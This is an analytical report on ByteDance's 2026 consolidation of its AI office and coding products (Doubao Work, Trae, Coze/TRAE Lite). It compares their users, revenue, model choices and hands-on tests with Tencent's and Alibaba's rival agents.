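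Companies, by contrast, were paying. Feishu took in more than 3 billion yuan in 2025, at least eight times what Doubao would earn in a year at LatePost's rate. ByteDance's language-model business had annualised revenue of $4 billion, more than 70 times Doubao's. Yicai Global's *China’s Office Agents Rivalry Shifts From Desktop to Enterprise Market* describes business customers as better able to pay and the market as harder for newcomers to enter. But Chinese companies are less used to paying for software than American ones, so these revenues may be harder to increase than they look.

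Tencent's accounts show that office products also have a cost problem. Five new AI products, including WorkBuddy, reduced its operating profit by 8.8 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026. But by November, WorkBuddy's annualised revenue had passed $500 million, a figure Tencent extrapolated from seven days of sales. On a daily basis, that is about nine times the income LatePost had reported for Doubao. Citi expected WorkBuddy's most valuable users to pay more readily than subscribers to music, video or even games. That comparison suggests many of the buyers would be individuals, who may pay for help with their work even if they won't pay to chat.

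ByteDance sounded more relaxed than the analysts. At the August meeting it said it was not worried about earning back its spending on models, because the potential market was large, though revenue was "still important" in Phoenix Technology's account. The need for paying companies explains the division of Feishu better than the Trae and Coze move, since only the July step is known to have combined sales teams.

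### Experiment and commitment

In the Huxiu commentary, Shi Can treats internal competition and merging as two stages of one method. Parallel teams are worth having while the market is uncertain, but once the company knows what to build, a second team mostly copies what the first has already made. In Shi's view, ByteDance had concluded by mid-2026 that AI for productive work was the right direction and that Doubao should lead it, so keeping similar teams apart would only use up resources.

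The reasoning is sound if the market had settled, but in important ways it had not. The leading product had reached the public only in March. Companies agreed that office workers wanted an agent that could finish whole tasks, but disagreed about how to build one. Huxiu distinguishes products built around the maker's own model, such as Doubao and Qwen Office, from those that offer a choice of models, such as WorkBuddy and Trae. ByteDance had one of each in July, which looks like a useful experiment. By November, Doubao Work also offered competitors' models, so its managers evidently came to see some merit in Trae's approach.

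ByteDance made a similar move in November 2021, when it put Toutiao, Xigua Video, search and several other Chinese services into Douyin. Toutiao had made ByteDance well known, but short video had since become the main way to attract an audience. Toutiao stopped being a separate unit but continued as an app. This precedent makes the 2026 plan look less drastic, since Trae and Coze could also survive as products after losing their independence.

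Douyin had already won when it absorbed Toutiao, whereas Doubao had won only as a consumer chatbot. Doubao had no separate office application until the day after the Trae and Coze reports, and it was not in the top three of the June ranking. ByteDance chose Doubao for its audience and its importance to the company's plans, before it had proved better than TRAE Work or Coze at office tasks. That choice was reasonable if reach decides this market, as Liang's idea of a backbone business implies, but premature if the quality of the agent does.

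The same 2021 reorganisation also put Feishu and related teams into their own unit. ByteDance broke up that unit less than five years later, so it does not treat such arrangements as permanent.

### Was the decision late?

ByteDance was still hiring for TRAE Work in June and July 2026, around the time it gave the product that name, and advertised the product on national television in August. When ByteDance reorganised Feishu on 30 July, it did not change TRAE Work, which Huxiu took the next day as a sign that the internal competition was continuing.

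These facts are compatible with an early decision. Recruiters often fill posts that managers approved months before, companies book television time in advance, and new Trae staff would still be useful under Zhao Qi. Senior executives may have settled everything in July and carried it out in two stages. The new name is harder to explain this way, because a company that already planned to combine TRAE Work with Doubao had little reason to relaunch it for the office market. ByteDance therefore probably made the decision in July or August, or decided to move the team before it had decided what to do with the product.

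If ByteDance decided late, the most likely triggers are its rivals' moves and the coming launch of Doubao Work. The competition changed in July, when Analysys published its ranking and both Tencent and Alibaba merged teams. Doubao Work was also almost ready, and ByteDance would soon have had to promote it against its own TRAE Work. Duplicated work alone doesn't explain why ByteDance acted in August, because the teams had been building similar tools for months, but it gave ByteDance a good reason to respond by merging teams instead of hiring more people.

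## The case against relying on Doubao alone

When several teams built similar products, ByteDance could turn to another team's work if one office agent turned out badly, though the duplication was wasteful. After August 2026, most of the plan depended on Doubao Work, which had no track record yet.

### No second team

In Huxiu, Shi Can mostly admires the way ByteDance merges teams but says the main danger is that the faster a company concentrates its resources, the more it wastes if it has picked the wrong direction.

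A single product also makes a wrong choice harder to notice. When Trae offered a choice of models and Doubao did not, ByteDance could see in its own records which approach users preferred and which tasks made them switch. With only one agent, it can see that users leave but not what they preferred elsewhere. Sharing one name adds to the risk, because a leak of company files from Doubao Work would also damage the chat app's reputation.

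Shi answers that ByteDance merges teams once it considers the direction clear, then keeps whatever has proved useful. Its games business shows the strength and limits of this approach. In November 2023, after investing heavily in games, ByteDance looked for buyers for the released titles that were doing well and closed most of the unreleased ones. In March 2024 it changed course again, returning the business to "incubation" under new management. It kept its publishing arm, its work on player-made content and some of its developers, but most of the unreleased games were gone. Shi concludes that no reorganisation could change how long games take to make or how often they fail.

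Office agents take much less time to build, which makes mistakes easier to correct. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, argues in Beijing Business Daily's *“豆包工作”上场* (2026) that the merger shortens decision-making and helps teams work together. The change in Doubao Work's models supports his argument, since ByteDance offered competitors' models to business customers 65 days after the launch and to everyone after 79 days.

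ByteDance acted quickly, but it only had to follow Tencent and Alibaba. Discovering a mistake that all three companies were making would have been harder. Their merged products closely resemble one another, and each company now has fewer teams trying something different.

### Will the product last?

Frequent reorganisation causes problems even when each change is sensible. Shi writes that it leaves teams less sure of their long-term responsibilities. An engineer who expects a new manager within a year has little reason to start a two-year rewrite, even if the software badly needs it. People may also leave, as Trae's former head, Shi Yang, did.

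Customers have a similar problem. A company that adopts an office agent has to train its staff, write instructions for recurring jobs and connect the agent to its other software. If ByteDance closes or replaces the product, a refund covers the subscription but not that work.

ByteDance renamed Feishu's assistant twice in under four months, once in August and again in December, when it opened AI coworkers to companies. TechNode, which dates the second version to September, describes the latest change as an upgrade, so customers probably gained functions, but they also had to learn a third name.

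ByteDance replied on 24 August with a promise about existing users' rights, but it didn't commit to keeping any product for a set period. It was reasonable to worry about this, since ByteDance also withdrew Coze's enterprise plans in 2026.

Doubao's competitors did not offer much more stability, though. Alibaba had merged three agents into Qwen Office only weeks before, and Tencent's WorkBuddy had been on the market only since March. The objection is therefore a reason for companies to delay buying any office agent, or to keep their files and instructions in a portable form, but only a weak reason to prefer Tencent or Alibaba.

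### What companies need

The main commercial objection to building an office business around Doubao is that ByteDance had much more experience with consumers than with companies. A consumer who gets a bad answer from a free chat app can ask again, but a company needs control over who sees what, a record of what the agent did, and someone to call when it stops working three years later.

ByteDance's answer was Feishu, which already had company accounts, access rights and documents. According to Wallstreetcn, the controls at launch also covered which devices could connect and how much each user could consume. Doubao Work was among the first office agents in China to pass two certifications, one for the abilities of office agents and one described as a cloud benchmark. Their names suggest that they test what the agent can do, so they may be weak evidence that it protects a buyer's data from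 leaks.

AI coworkers made further use of Feishu's structure. Each has its own identity and permissions, and can have a name, a department and a reporting manager. It joins the company through an approval process, and employees can then give it tasks in chats, documents and meetings.

An AI coworker shared by several people raises a problem that a personal agent largely avoids, because a personal agent is limited to files that its own user can open. If a finance manager and an intern share an AI coworker that is allowed to read the salary folder, the intern could get the salaries by asking for them, unless the coworker checks who is asking. A company therefore has to decide both what the coworker may read and who may give it which tasks.

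Mistakes can also do more damage. With authorisation, AI coworkers can connect to customer databases and factory-management software, fill in forms and change records. Companies use them to transfer inventory, restock shops and prepare weekly reports. An employee can correct a poor report before sending it, but a wrong stock transfer may lead to goods being shipped by mistake. ByteDance says more than 1,000 companies have connected to the service, TechNode reports. That shows interest from businesses, but newly activated customers get a 14-day free trial, and the figure doesn't separate out those who pay.

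#### Companies that use WeCom

Feishu's access rights and documents help only companies that use Feishu. A company that runs on Tencent's WeCom has its conversations and contacts there, and WorkBuddy can use WeCom directly. Doubao Work could still handle files on an employee's computer or operate a browser, but it would lack the background information that ByteDance presented as its main advantage. Companies on Alibaba's DingTalk have a similar reason to choose Qwen Office.

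An industry insider quoted in Lv Qian's *字节、腾讯同时披露核心数据 AI办公进入实战期* (2026) says that individuals start using WorkBuddy and their employers then take notice, while Doubao Work and Qwen Office enter companies through workplace software those companies already have.

To reach companies outside Feishu, ByteDance would have to either persuade them to change their workplace software or follow Tencent's route through individual employees. Doubao's large audience should help it reach those employees. In November ByteDance also made it easier for individuals to switch by letting them import conversations and saved memories from products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code. A company can't move years of WeCom records that way. The Feishu reply is therefore convincing for existing Feishu customers but much weaker for everyone else.

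### The choice of models

Early users complained that Doubao Work ran only on Doubao's models. WorkBuddy already offered Tencent's own Hunyuan model alongside GLM, MiniMax, Kimi and DeepSeek. The complaint mattered more because Liang had admitted in August that ByteDance's models lagged, and Doubao Work customers couldn't switch to another model within the product.

This objection no longer holds. ByteDance made Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash available to team and enterprise customers on 29 October and to users generally on 12 November, according to Phoenix Technology's *豆包工作接入Kimi、GLM和DeepSeek模型，不同模型按倍率消耗额度* (2026). ByteDance's own Doubao 2.1 Lite and Pro remained available.

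Each task uses credits, and the selection page shows a multiplier for each model. For example, a task that takes 20 credits at a multiplier of 1 would take 10 at a multiplier of 0.5. Users can therefore save a model with a higher multiplier for difficult analysis and use one with a lower multiplier for routine summaries.

Companies don't have to sign a contract with each outside model's developer, because ByteDance deducts the usage from AI points they already hold. Administrators can restrict models by employee, department or group. Li Yutong's *豆包工作开放企业第三方模型调用能力* (2026) reports that ByteDance turned the outside models on by default. A company that has approved only Doubao's models for its documents therefore has to switch the others off.

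A columnist for DoNews argues that no model stays ahead for long and that an office agent depends on both its model and the software that manages its steps, background information and tools. If so, ByteDance can build a good office agent without having the best model.

The columnist tested this with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, asking Doubao Work for an animated web page of a rocket launching and returning to its tower. In about 50 minutes, it produced a working page with nine flight stages and a playback control. The task used 19.6 credits, less than a tenth of the 200 that users receive free each day, though the column's summary gives 19.6 as the total for all three tasks in the test. Credit use was low partly because ByteDance had temporarily reduced the model's multiplier. The test did not include WorkBuddy, so it cannot show whose surrounding software is better.

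### Users, prices and sales since the launch

QuestMobile provides the most useful comparison of users. It counted monthly users of all three products across devices in October 2026, and Jiemian News's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026) reports the figures. The companies' own figures are less comparable. ByteDance published its numbers on 18 November, on what Phoenix Technology describes as a poster, and Tencent included its own in its quarterly results the same day. Yicai Global compared the two announcements but gave neither daily users nor revenue for Qwen Office.

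| Measure | Doubao Work | WorkBuddy | Qwen Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users in October, counted by QuestMobile (Jiemian News) | 19.3 million | 36.7 million | 46.7 million |
| Daily users in November, from the companies (Yicai Global) | More than 8 million | More than 10 million | No comparable figure |
| Revenue at a yearly rate, from the companies (Yicai Global) | More than 2 billion yuan (about $300 million), business customers only | More than $500 million, based on seven days | No comparable figure |

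Doubao Work gained users quickly for a product released in late August, but it was a clear third. Doubao's audience was the main reason to expect it to succeed. Yet even if all of Doubao Work's October users had come from the Doubao app, they would have been only about one in 20 of the app's June users.

The market for office agents was also growing fast without much help from ByteDance. QuestMobile put the total at 193 million monthly users, 84.4% more than in July. Doubao Work can account for at most 22% of that increase of about 88 million.

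Doubao Work had about half as many monthly users as WorkBuddy, but ByteDance's figure for its daily users is roughly four fifths of WorkBuddy's. Doubao Work's users may open it more often, perhaps because many of them work in Feishu all day. It may also have grown in early November, or ByteDance may count people whom QuestMobile misses, such as those who use the agent inside Feishu. Because the monthly and daily figures come from different sources and months, the higher daily ratio is not good evidence that Doubao Work's users are more loyal.

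Alibaba's Qwen Office had an early lead in users. Ye Xiaodan (叶晓丹, 2026) reported in *千问办公上线首月用户数突破3000万，企业用户占比过半* that it passed 30 million users in its first month, more than half of them business users. That count doesn't measure how often they used it.

Analysys, which produced the June ranking led by WorkBuddy, found a different order when it surveyed 1,200 office-agent users. According to Lv, 55% had used WorkBuddy in the previous three months, with Qwen Office and Doubao Work behind it. Of those who named WorkBuddy as their main product, 92% used it frequently, compared with 88% for Qwen Office. Lv gives no comparable figure for Doubao Work. The two firms disagree about which product leads, but both put Doubao Work behind WorkBuddy.

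#### What users pay

Many of Doubao Work's users probably paid nothing. In mid-November, National Business Daily reported that new users of the desktop version still received a free 30-day subscription. Someone who signed in on 20 October was still in the free month when ByteDance announced its eight million daily users. Small, simple tasks were free in any case, and ByteDance had added discounts for certain hours on working days and holidays.

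The November announcements explained credits and discounts but did not give a monthly price for Doubao Work. The closest comparison is the professional edition of the Doubao app, which starts at 68 yuan a month, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (June 25)* (2026). Income from individuals is hard to estimate from the user figures without knowing Doubao Work's price and the share of users who pay it.

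#### What companies pay

ByteDance's revenue figure is annual recurring revenue, which is what its current business subscriptions would bring in over a year if they all continued. Tencent instead extrapolated a yearly figure from one week's sales of about $9.6 million. Lv points out that a month is normally the shortest sensible period for such a calculation and that a quarter is steadier. One good week, such as one after a promotion, can make the yearly figure much too high. WorkBuddy still grew, with third-quarter revenue more than five times that of the second quarter.

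The figures also cover different customers. ByteDance's excludes individuals, whereas Tencent's is a total for WorkBuddy, so they don't show that Doubao Work earned 60% as much as WorkBuddy. Doubao Work's total would be higher with individual subscriptions included, and its business sales could even exceed WorkBuddy's, which Tencent didn't report separately.

Doubao Work's 2 billion yuan is a lot for a product less than three months old, and it weakens the objection that companies would not trust ByteDance. The product reached about two thirds of Feishu's 2025 level almost at once. Lv attributes much of the 2 billion yuan to Feishu's customers.

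Some of the 2 billion yuan may be revenue that Feishu was already earning. Doubao Work replaced the Doubao Enterprise Edition inside Feishu, and ByteDance may have moved existing contracts to the new name. ByteDance has not published a breakdown. Customers who signed one-year contracts at the launch will not have to decide whether to renew until August 2027.

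## What happened to Trae, and whether the overlap ended

Under the August plan, ByteDance would combine TRAE Work with Doubao's office functions and keep only Trae's code editor and command-line tool as a separate line. Instead, on 9 October, it merged TRAE Work with TRAE Code, its name at the time for the developer client. The combined product still makes documents, slides and news briefings, so Trae has not left office work to Doubao Work. This suggests that a shared manager is not enough to stop two teams from building the same thing.

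### One Trae with two modes

ByteDance named the merged product simply Trae and called it a development platform for every stage of a project. According to Shen, the announcement promised to keep serving developers and to serve more people who want to create things with AI.

Trae now has an agent mode and an IDE mode, which is the familiar editor. Releasebot's *TRAE Release Notes* (2026), a copy of ByteDance's list of changes, dates the agent screen to 8 October. From one window, a user can direct several agents working on different projects, run tasks in the cloud and schedule others for later. The window also collects the results, including code, documents, slides, images and videos.

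ByteDance illustrated the merger with the example of an event sign-up website. Building one involves settling the registration rules, choosing the questions for the form, writing the code, testing it and preparing instructions. In a review carried by DoNews, the Chinese publication Xin Lichang (新立场) points out that this work used to be split between two programs. The requirements might be in TRAE Work, the code in TRAE Code and the test results in an old chat, so the developer first had to work out where the job had stopped.

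In the new version, both modes share the same project and background information, so nobody has to import anything when switching. *新版TRAE实测*, a review by Hao Xin and Gao Xiaoyang (郝鑫、高晓阳, 2026) for the outlet Guangzi Xingqiu, tested this with a small bookkeeping tool. The reviewers asked agent mode for a web page with an entry form, a list of transactions, monthly totals and a pie chart of spending. About 20 minutes later they had a page that worked in a browser, and a button in the top right corner opened its code in the editor. When the text in one box overlapped, they clicked the box and described the problem, and Trae fixed it without changing anything around it.

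Chat histories and credits moved to the new product too. On 15 October, ByteDance added a tool that finds an installed copy of TRAE Work, transfers its agent data and offers to uninstall it. Because uninstalling was optional, some people could presumably keep the old program for a while, but ByteDance clearly expected them to move to the new Trae rather than to Doubao Work.

The merger was a smaller step than it sounds, because in June TRAE's international website was already advertising a test version of TRAE Work with separate modes for office work and code.

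### Where the office functions went

Hao and Gao think the merger carried out the August plan. In their reading, Trae absorbed the parts of TRAE Work that help with development and returned the office functions to Doubao. Xin Lichang argued nearly the opposite a week later, saying that ByteDance was simplifying its organisation while Trae kept adding functions.

Trae's features fit Xin Lichang's account better. Its list of finished work includes Word files, slide decks and reports alongside code changes. Hao and Gao also tested a clerical task, a briefing at seven every weekday morning on the previous 24 hours of AI news. They ran it manually once and got a relevant briefing. They say Trae inherited this kind of automation from TRAE Work, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the office functions had gone to Doubao.

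They are right about the marketing, however. ByteDance stopped promoting a separate Trae product for office workers and now presents Trae as a tool for making software. On 30 November it likewise presented version 2.0 of TRAE Bao (TRAE宝) as a personal assistant for developers. 快科技's *字节跳动TRAE宝2.0发布！开发者AI个人助理* (2026) reports that the assistant moved from the user's computer to the cloud and gained a phone app, and that ByteDance was releasing the update gradually. Developers can assign a job by phone and leave it running while their office computer is asleep.

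Even this assistant comes close to office work. Dong Daoli (董道力), who reviewed it in 网易's *从处理琐碎日常，到真正的提高效率，TRAE 宝如何成为 PA 的分水岭* (2026), began by asking for a tool that collects company announcements, funding news and posts from start-up forums and writes them up as a Feishu document. Dong wanted a reusable tool, which makes it a programming task, but an office worker who only needed the document could have asked Doubao Work for it. Dong also ran a second project, a shooting game, and changed both from a phone without the assistant confusing them. Dong barely criticizes TRAE Bao, so the review is better evidence of how ByteDance wants people to use the assistant than of how reliable it is.

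Some of the overlap is hard to avoid, because software projects involve paperwork and people who get a web page from an office agent will ask it for a more complicated one. Doubao Work had also moved in this direction and could build simple applications and assign parts of a task to different agents. Zhao Qi could have ordered both teams to stop at an agreed boundary, but that would have made each product less useful.

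The October merger came only 46 days after the August reports, and the new version included a redesigned main screen, connections to remote computers and projects spread over several folders. The Trae team had therefore probably started on it before joining Doubao, so it may be weak evidence of what Zhao wanted in the long run. TRAE Bao 2.0 is somewhat better evidence, because by then the team had been in the Doubao group for three months and was still extending Trae.

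The move therefore removed one separate office application but did not end the overlap. It may still have reduced duplicated engineering. For example, Trae and Doubao Work could use the same software to make slides while remaining separate programs. ByteDance has not disclosed how much the two products share.

### A developer who only wanted the editor

The merger made Trae less convenient for at least one existing user, a developer who had always worked in TRAE IDE. After the update, the program opened in agent mode, so the developer had to switch to IDE mode and select the previous project again before writing code. There was no clear setting to choose the opening mode, and closing the window left the program running in the system tray. The developer asked on Trae's official forum for an option for people who only use the editor.

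An extra click or two matters more in a tool people open every morning than in one they use monthly. The new default also puts the agent first for people who may have chosen Trae for its editor. One post isn't enough to tell how many developers minded, though, and ByteDance could fix the problem with a single setting.

ByteDance's list of changes for 20 October does not mention such a setting, though it includes a more prominent green button for agent mode and a choice of keyboard shortcuts for sending messages. Releasebot has no entries after that date, so ByteDance may have added the setting later.

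### The same dashboard from both products

Xin Lichang gave Doubao Work and Trae the same materials and instructions to see whether the professional tool did better. The testers wrote 12 mock employee comments and asked for an offline dashboard for managing them, notes for a review meeting, and a record of the checks. Each product started in its usual mode.

In a second round, the testers asked both products to close some old comments, add new ones and provide a filter for overdue items. The dashboard also had to keep changes to a comment's status after the user reloaded the page.

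| | Doubao Work | Trae |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 3 min 45 s | 19 min 25 s |
| Round of changes | About 4 min | 18 min 5 s |
| Checks by the product | No test in a browser | Tested in a browser and fixed a missing overdue label |
| Xin Lichang's own checks | Passed | Passed |

Doubao Work finished both rounds in under eight minutes, while Trae took more than 37. This is a large advantage for someone who needs a simple dashboard for a meeting that afternoon. Xin Lichang concludes that users have little reason to open Trae for such a job.

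Trae spent part of its extra time checking its work. It opened the dashboard in a browser, found that it had failed to mark an overdue item and fixed this before delivery. Doubao Work skipped this step, though the testers later found that its dashboard worked. An office worker using Doubao Work would have to check the dashboard or risk an error, so Doubao Work may save less working time than the table suggests. The review does not break down Trae's 37 minutes, but testing a page with 12 comments seems unlikely to account for most of the difference.

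Each product also did the task only once, and a second trial might have produced different times or an error in either dashboard. But Trae took about as long to build the bookkeeping tool in Hao and Gao's review, which suggests that its slowness on the dashboard was not a fluke.

The test is much less informative about software that people will use for years. The dashboard had no user accounts, access rights or connection to a company's live data. If a department kept such a tool for a year and asked for 40 changes, the 30th might break a filter from the first week, and a developer who did not write the original code might have to find out why. Two rounds of work on 12 comments cannot show whether a product that builds quickly leaves code that is hard to repair, and Xin Lichang cautions that they do not show which product would be more reliable over months.

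Trae's advantage in long projects is plausible but untested. In IDE mode, a developer can inspect every file and run the program step by step, which should help when something breaks. But a good editor does not guarantee that the agent writes maintainable code.

### Two products and the work between them

The case for keeping both products is that they suit different people. If a company actually used the dashboard, comments might arrive through a Feishu table or group chat, and some might be for managers only. Doubao Work is suited to handling those comments because it connects to Feishu, and an employee who wants a summary of them doesn't need to see any code.

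The department might soon want new comments to appear on the dashboard automatically, or everyone's screen to update when a manager closes an item. Somebody would then have to maintain the dashboard as software, and Trae's editor would be useful to that person. Keeping a separate product for developers therefore makes sense even if Doubao Work is faster at producing the first version.

Problems arise when a job passes from one product to another. An office worker might settle the requirements in Doubao Work, a developer might build the software in Trae, and the department might approve it in Feishu. Trae can help with part of this. With permission, it can read and edit Feishu documents and tables, generate code and tests from a written specification, and record its progress in Feishu.

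That arrangement passes on documents but not necessarily the work that produced them. Xin Lichang found no public evidence that Doubao Work and Trae share chat histories, project files or records of unfinished tasks. If the office worker explained to Doubao Work why the form must not ask for a home address, but nobody wrote this into the specification, the developer would not learn of it and Trae might add the question back.

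Trae's own office assistant has similar gaps. It keeps conversations from different messaging apps separate, so instructions given in one app don't carry over to another. In a group chat, only the person who created the assistant can give it tasks, and everyone else can only view the record. Doubao's AI coworkers were designed for several colleagues to share, which gives a team a good reason to use them instead.

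How much the division matters depends on how often someone needs both products. A programmer who never opens Doubao Work is unaffected, but in a small company one person may write both the proposal and the code, and would have to explain the same project twice. ByteDance could solve this by letting both products read the same project record, without closing either. Having one manager in charge of both teams should make that easier, and a shared record would be a more useful result of the reorganisation than removing every duplicated function.

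#### A shared account

ByteDance planned at least a shared sign-in for Trae, Doubao and Feishu. DoNews' *TRAE账号将于11月18日自动升级为豆包飞书账号*, published on 6 November, reported that Trae accounts would move to Doubao and Feishu's account system from 18 November. Users would sign in with their existing phone number, and ByteDance would create a shared account for anyone who lacked one. Users would keep their code, projects, history and paid memberships. The same account would also work for other ByteDance products, including Pico virtual-reality headsets.

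DoNews labels this brief as generated by a language model, so its details are less reliable than those of an ordinary news report. The plan does fit ByteDance's earlier work to connect Doubao and Feishu, which was under way well before it moved Trae. On 29 June, *打通飞书账号 消息称豆包灰度测试社交功能* (Bianews, 2026) relayed a blogger's discovery that people could sign in to the web version of Feishu with a Doubao account, although most Feishu functions were still unavailable to them. Feishu's user agreement also allowed people to sign in to the Doubao Enterprise Edition with a Feishu account.

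It is unclear whether Trae's accounts moved on 18 November. On 4 December, when ByteDance announced that Coze would become TRAE Lite, it still let users link a "TRAE account", according to IT之家's *字节“扣子”品牌12月11日起将升级为TRAE轻量版* (2026). Trae accounts may have kept their name after moving to the shared system, or ByteDance may not have finished the change.

A single account for both products would leave users with one fewer password to remember and make it easier to apply the same access rights in both. It would not by itself give Trae access to the conversation in which a colleague had explained the job to Doubao Work.

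### The command-line tool and the international version

TRAE IDE became the merged product's IDE mode, but it is less clear what happened to TRAE CLI. The October announcement covered only TRAE Work and TRAE Code, and the reviews of the new version do not describe a command-line tool. In June, TRAE's international website still listed the CLI as "coming soon" and offered a plug-in that adds Trae's functions to other companies' editors.

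Trae's international version had lost one of its main attractions, Anthropic's Claude models, before the move to Doubao. On 4 November 2025, users posted an email from ByteDance announcing the withdrawal. GMT8 Press' *Byte and Tencent's AI programming tools have both removed the Claude model* (2025) suggests that Anthropic's tighter terms of service were the likely reason. ByteDance pointed to the remaining models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi and DeepSeek. Hao and Gao believe that losing Claude damaged developers' trust in Trae while rivals such as Cursor were drawing users away.

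Some paying customers abroad were unhappy by the summer of 2026. In *Trae International Won't Update Its Models*, Bai Dexin (白德鑫, 2026), who had subscribed for a year, complained about outdated models, recurring bugs and unanswered refund requests, and collected similar posts from other users. The article was published on 1 August, more than three weeks before the reports about the Trae team, so the move cannot have caused these problems. It appeared on a developer site run by Tencent, a ByteDance competitor, though Bai seems to have written it as a dissatisfied customer.

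It is unclear whether the October merger reached users abroad. The English release notes describe the new Trae without identifying the edition, but they may cover the Chinese one, because an August entry mentions Feishu documents rather than Lark. The account change also looks limited to China, because ByteDance's main assistant abroad is Dola rather than Doubao, although the DoNews brief describes the change as applying to all users. The international edition could therefore develop separately for some time and benefit less than the Chinese edition from Doubao's audience and Feishu's data.

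### Shi Yang's departure

On the day of the merger, Shen reported that Shi Yang, Trae's former head, had left before the National Day holiday at the start of October. Shen's sources said Shi was starting a company to make AI office products with Fu Yue (傅越), who had recently left as ByteDance's head of AI data and security. The company had reportedly completed its first funding round at a valuation of about $200 million.

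DoNews reported the same details that afternoon but credited a post on the messaging app WeChat by someone nicknamed Shen Ma (申妈). Shen Ma may well be Shen Xiaofei, in which case the two reports have a single origin. Hao and Gao found better support for the departure itself on Shi's profile page, where Shi listed the ByteDance job as ending in September 2026 and a new project in "stealth mode" as starting the same month. The page does not confirm the partner, the field or the valuation.

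The reorganisation is unlikely to have been the original cause of Shi's departure, though it may have confirmed a decision to leave, since Shi had run a product with its own identity and would have had to work under Doubao's management. Shen says that by 9 October investors had been hearing of the departure for more than two months. The rumours had therefore begun by early August, before the press reported the Trae move, although Shi could have known of the plan before the public did. Shi had also founded a company before, the identity-management firm Yufu Technology, which Tencent later bought.

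## What happened to Coze, and whether a separate agent builder can last

On 29 October 2026, ByteDance announced that it would withdraw Coze's enterprise plans. On 4 December, it announced that the Chinese service, Kouzi, would become TRAE Lite (TRAE轻量版) a week later. The new name is a surprise because Zhitong Finance (智通财经) and other outlets had reported in August that ByteDance would combine Coze with Doubao's office functions.

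### The end of the enterprise plans

The newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily (南方都市报) gives the fullest account of the October notice. From 30 November 2026, new customers could no longer buy the Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Flagship plans. Existing customers can still renew or add seats, but no purchase can run beyond 31 December 2027, when both plans end. Companies that had signed a contract but not completed their order had to ask their account manager what would happen.

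Older plans sold through Volcano Engine end sooner, on 31 December 2026. They include a personal plan as well as team and enterprise plans. ByteDance will refund any unused time to the customer's Volcano Engine account. These customers had nine weeks' notice, compared with 14 months for those on the newer plans.

On 4 November, National Business Daily reported a gentler wording, in which ByteDance was "pausing" sales to new customers while it combined and upgraded its services for companies and worked on new products and plans. It is unclear whether ByteDance had changed the notice or reporters had picked different sentences from it. The decision stood either way, as the same report still referred to the complete withdrawal of the existing plans, and other outlets repeated the 2027 date afterwards. ByteDance may sell to these companies again, but the product could be a new Coze plan or simply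 Doubao Work.

Some coverage instead overstated the change. Southern Metropolis Daily's headline on 5 November announced that Coze would shut down completely, but the article described only the end of certain plans. Yunyingpai pointed out the same morning that the product itself was not closing. The December announcement confirms this, since it renames Coze's personal plans and keeps them on sale.

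### Moving a workflow elsewhere

ByteDance said in the notice that it would later explain how customers could export and back up their conversations, memories, files, programming projects and low-code workflows. It does not appear to have done so by 4 December, less than four weeks before the older plans end. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether customers on those plans could keep using their workspaces on a free plan.

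An export tool would solve only part of the problem. Suppose a retailer has a workflow that reads complaints, looks up each order and drafts a reply. An exported file could preserve the steps and the instructions for the model. The retailer would still have to give the new service access to its order database, replace any plug-in that exists only on Coze, and then test the whole workflow again.

Tencent's customers have already had this experience. Tencent closed Yuanqi (元器), its platform for building agents without code, on 9 November and directed users to its Agent Development Platform (ADP). Users can export their data until 9 January 2027, but those who move to ADP have to rewrite their prompts, set up custom tools again and reconnect their WeChat public accounts, according to Phoenix Technology's *一年卖了5000万，第一批明星AI产品还是下线了* (2026). Automatic replies stopped for anyone who had not moved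 by the closing date.

Companies with their own engineers could instead switch to the open-source Coze Studio. Its licence lets them keep using the copies they already have, whatever ByteDance does with the hosted service. They would need to run the servers and might have to fix bugs themselves, since neither announcement covers the open-source project's future. It is also unclear whether Coze Studio could open everything a company had built in the hosted version.

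### Coze becomes TRAE Lite

The name change is due on 11 December and applies to the website, desktop program and phone app. IT之家 reports that ByteDance promised to keep existing functions, paid entitlements and workspace data the same. To promote the change, ByteDance doubled the free credits for logging in, so personal users can collect 120 a day until 15 December.

Users will be able to choose whether to link a TRAE Lite account to a Trae account. Linking combines the credits from both accounts, including those bought or earned as rewards. A membership bought in one product will also work in the other. Someone who already pays for both keeps both memberships, and the higher one applies to any function that depends on membership level.

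TRAE Lite's four personal plans will be called Lite, Pro, Pro+ and Ultra, names ByteDance chose to match Trae's. Eligible subscribers who keep renewing will pay their old price. ByteDance listed no plan for companies, so the announcement doesn't include the replacement ByteDance had mentioned in the autumn.

Coze's main site and Coze Programming will both move to new web addresses under Trae's domain. From 11 December to 7 January 2027, the old addresses will forward visitors to the new ones, where they will have to log in again. After that, the old addresses will stop working. The API addresses, which other software uses to call Coze agents, will not change, so a company whose website sends customers' questions to an agent should not have to alter anything in December. However, ByteDance gave this assurance only for the current change, and keeping the API addresses does not extend enterprise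 plans that are about to end.

The announcement is about the Chinese brand. It lists only Chinese addresses and does not mention the international service, so it gives no basis for predicting whether that service will keep the name Coze, join the international version of Trae or close.

#### Why Trae?

Coze had been moving closer to Trae since turning to programming in December 2025, so the new name makes sense. But Jiemian News, in *Coze企业版将下线，独立开发工具生存空间被AI办公挤占* (2026), found Coze hard to distinguish from Doubao Work, so placing it under Doubao would have been reasonable too.

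A column in TMTPost, *字节的AI战略收拢* (2026), predicted on 4 November that ByteDance would split Coze, moving its office features to Doubao Work and returning its development features to developers. The December announcement fits the second half of that prediction. It also leaves both products that ByteDance was going to combine with Doubao's office functions, TRAE Work and Coze, under the Trae name. All of them belong to Zhao Qi's group, so the choice of name affects what customers see more than who is in charge.

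It also leaves two similar products under one brand. Someone who wants a small web application could ask for it in Trae's agent mode or in TRAE Lite. Shared credits make it cheaper to try both, but ByteDance has not explained which one to choose.

### Do stronger models make workflows unnecessary?

In the DoNews column *份额第一却被字节下线*, Li Yan (李彦, 2026) argues that drawing a workflow on a canvas was a temporary solution for weak models. Early models could summarise an article but could not reliably find the right articles, remove duplicates and sort the rest. Coze let people divide the job into steps small enough for the model to manage. Li argues that the canvas becomes extra work once a model can plan the steps itself.

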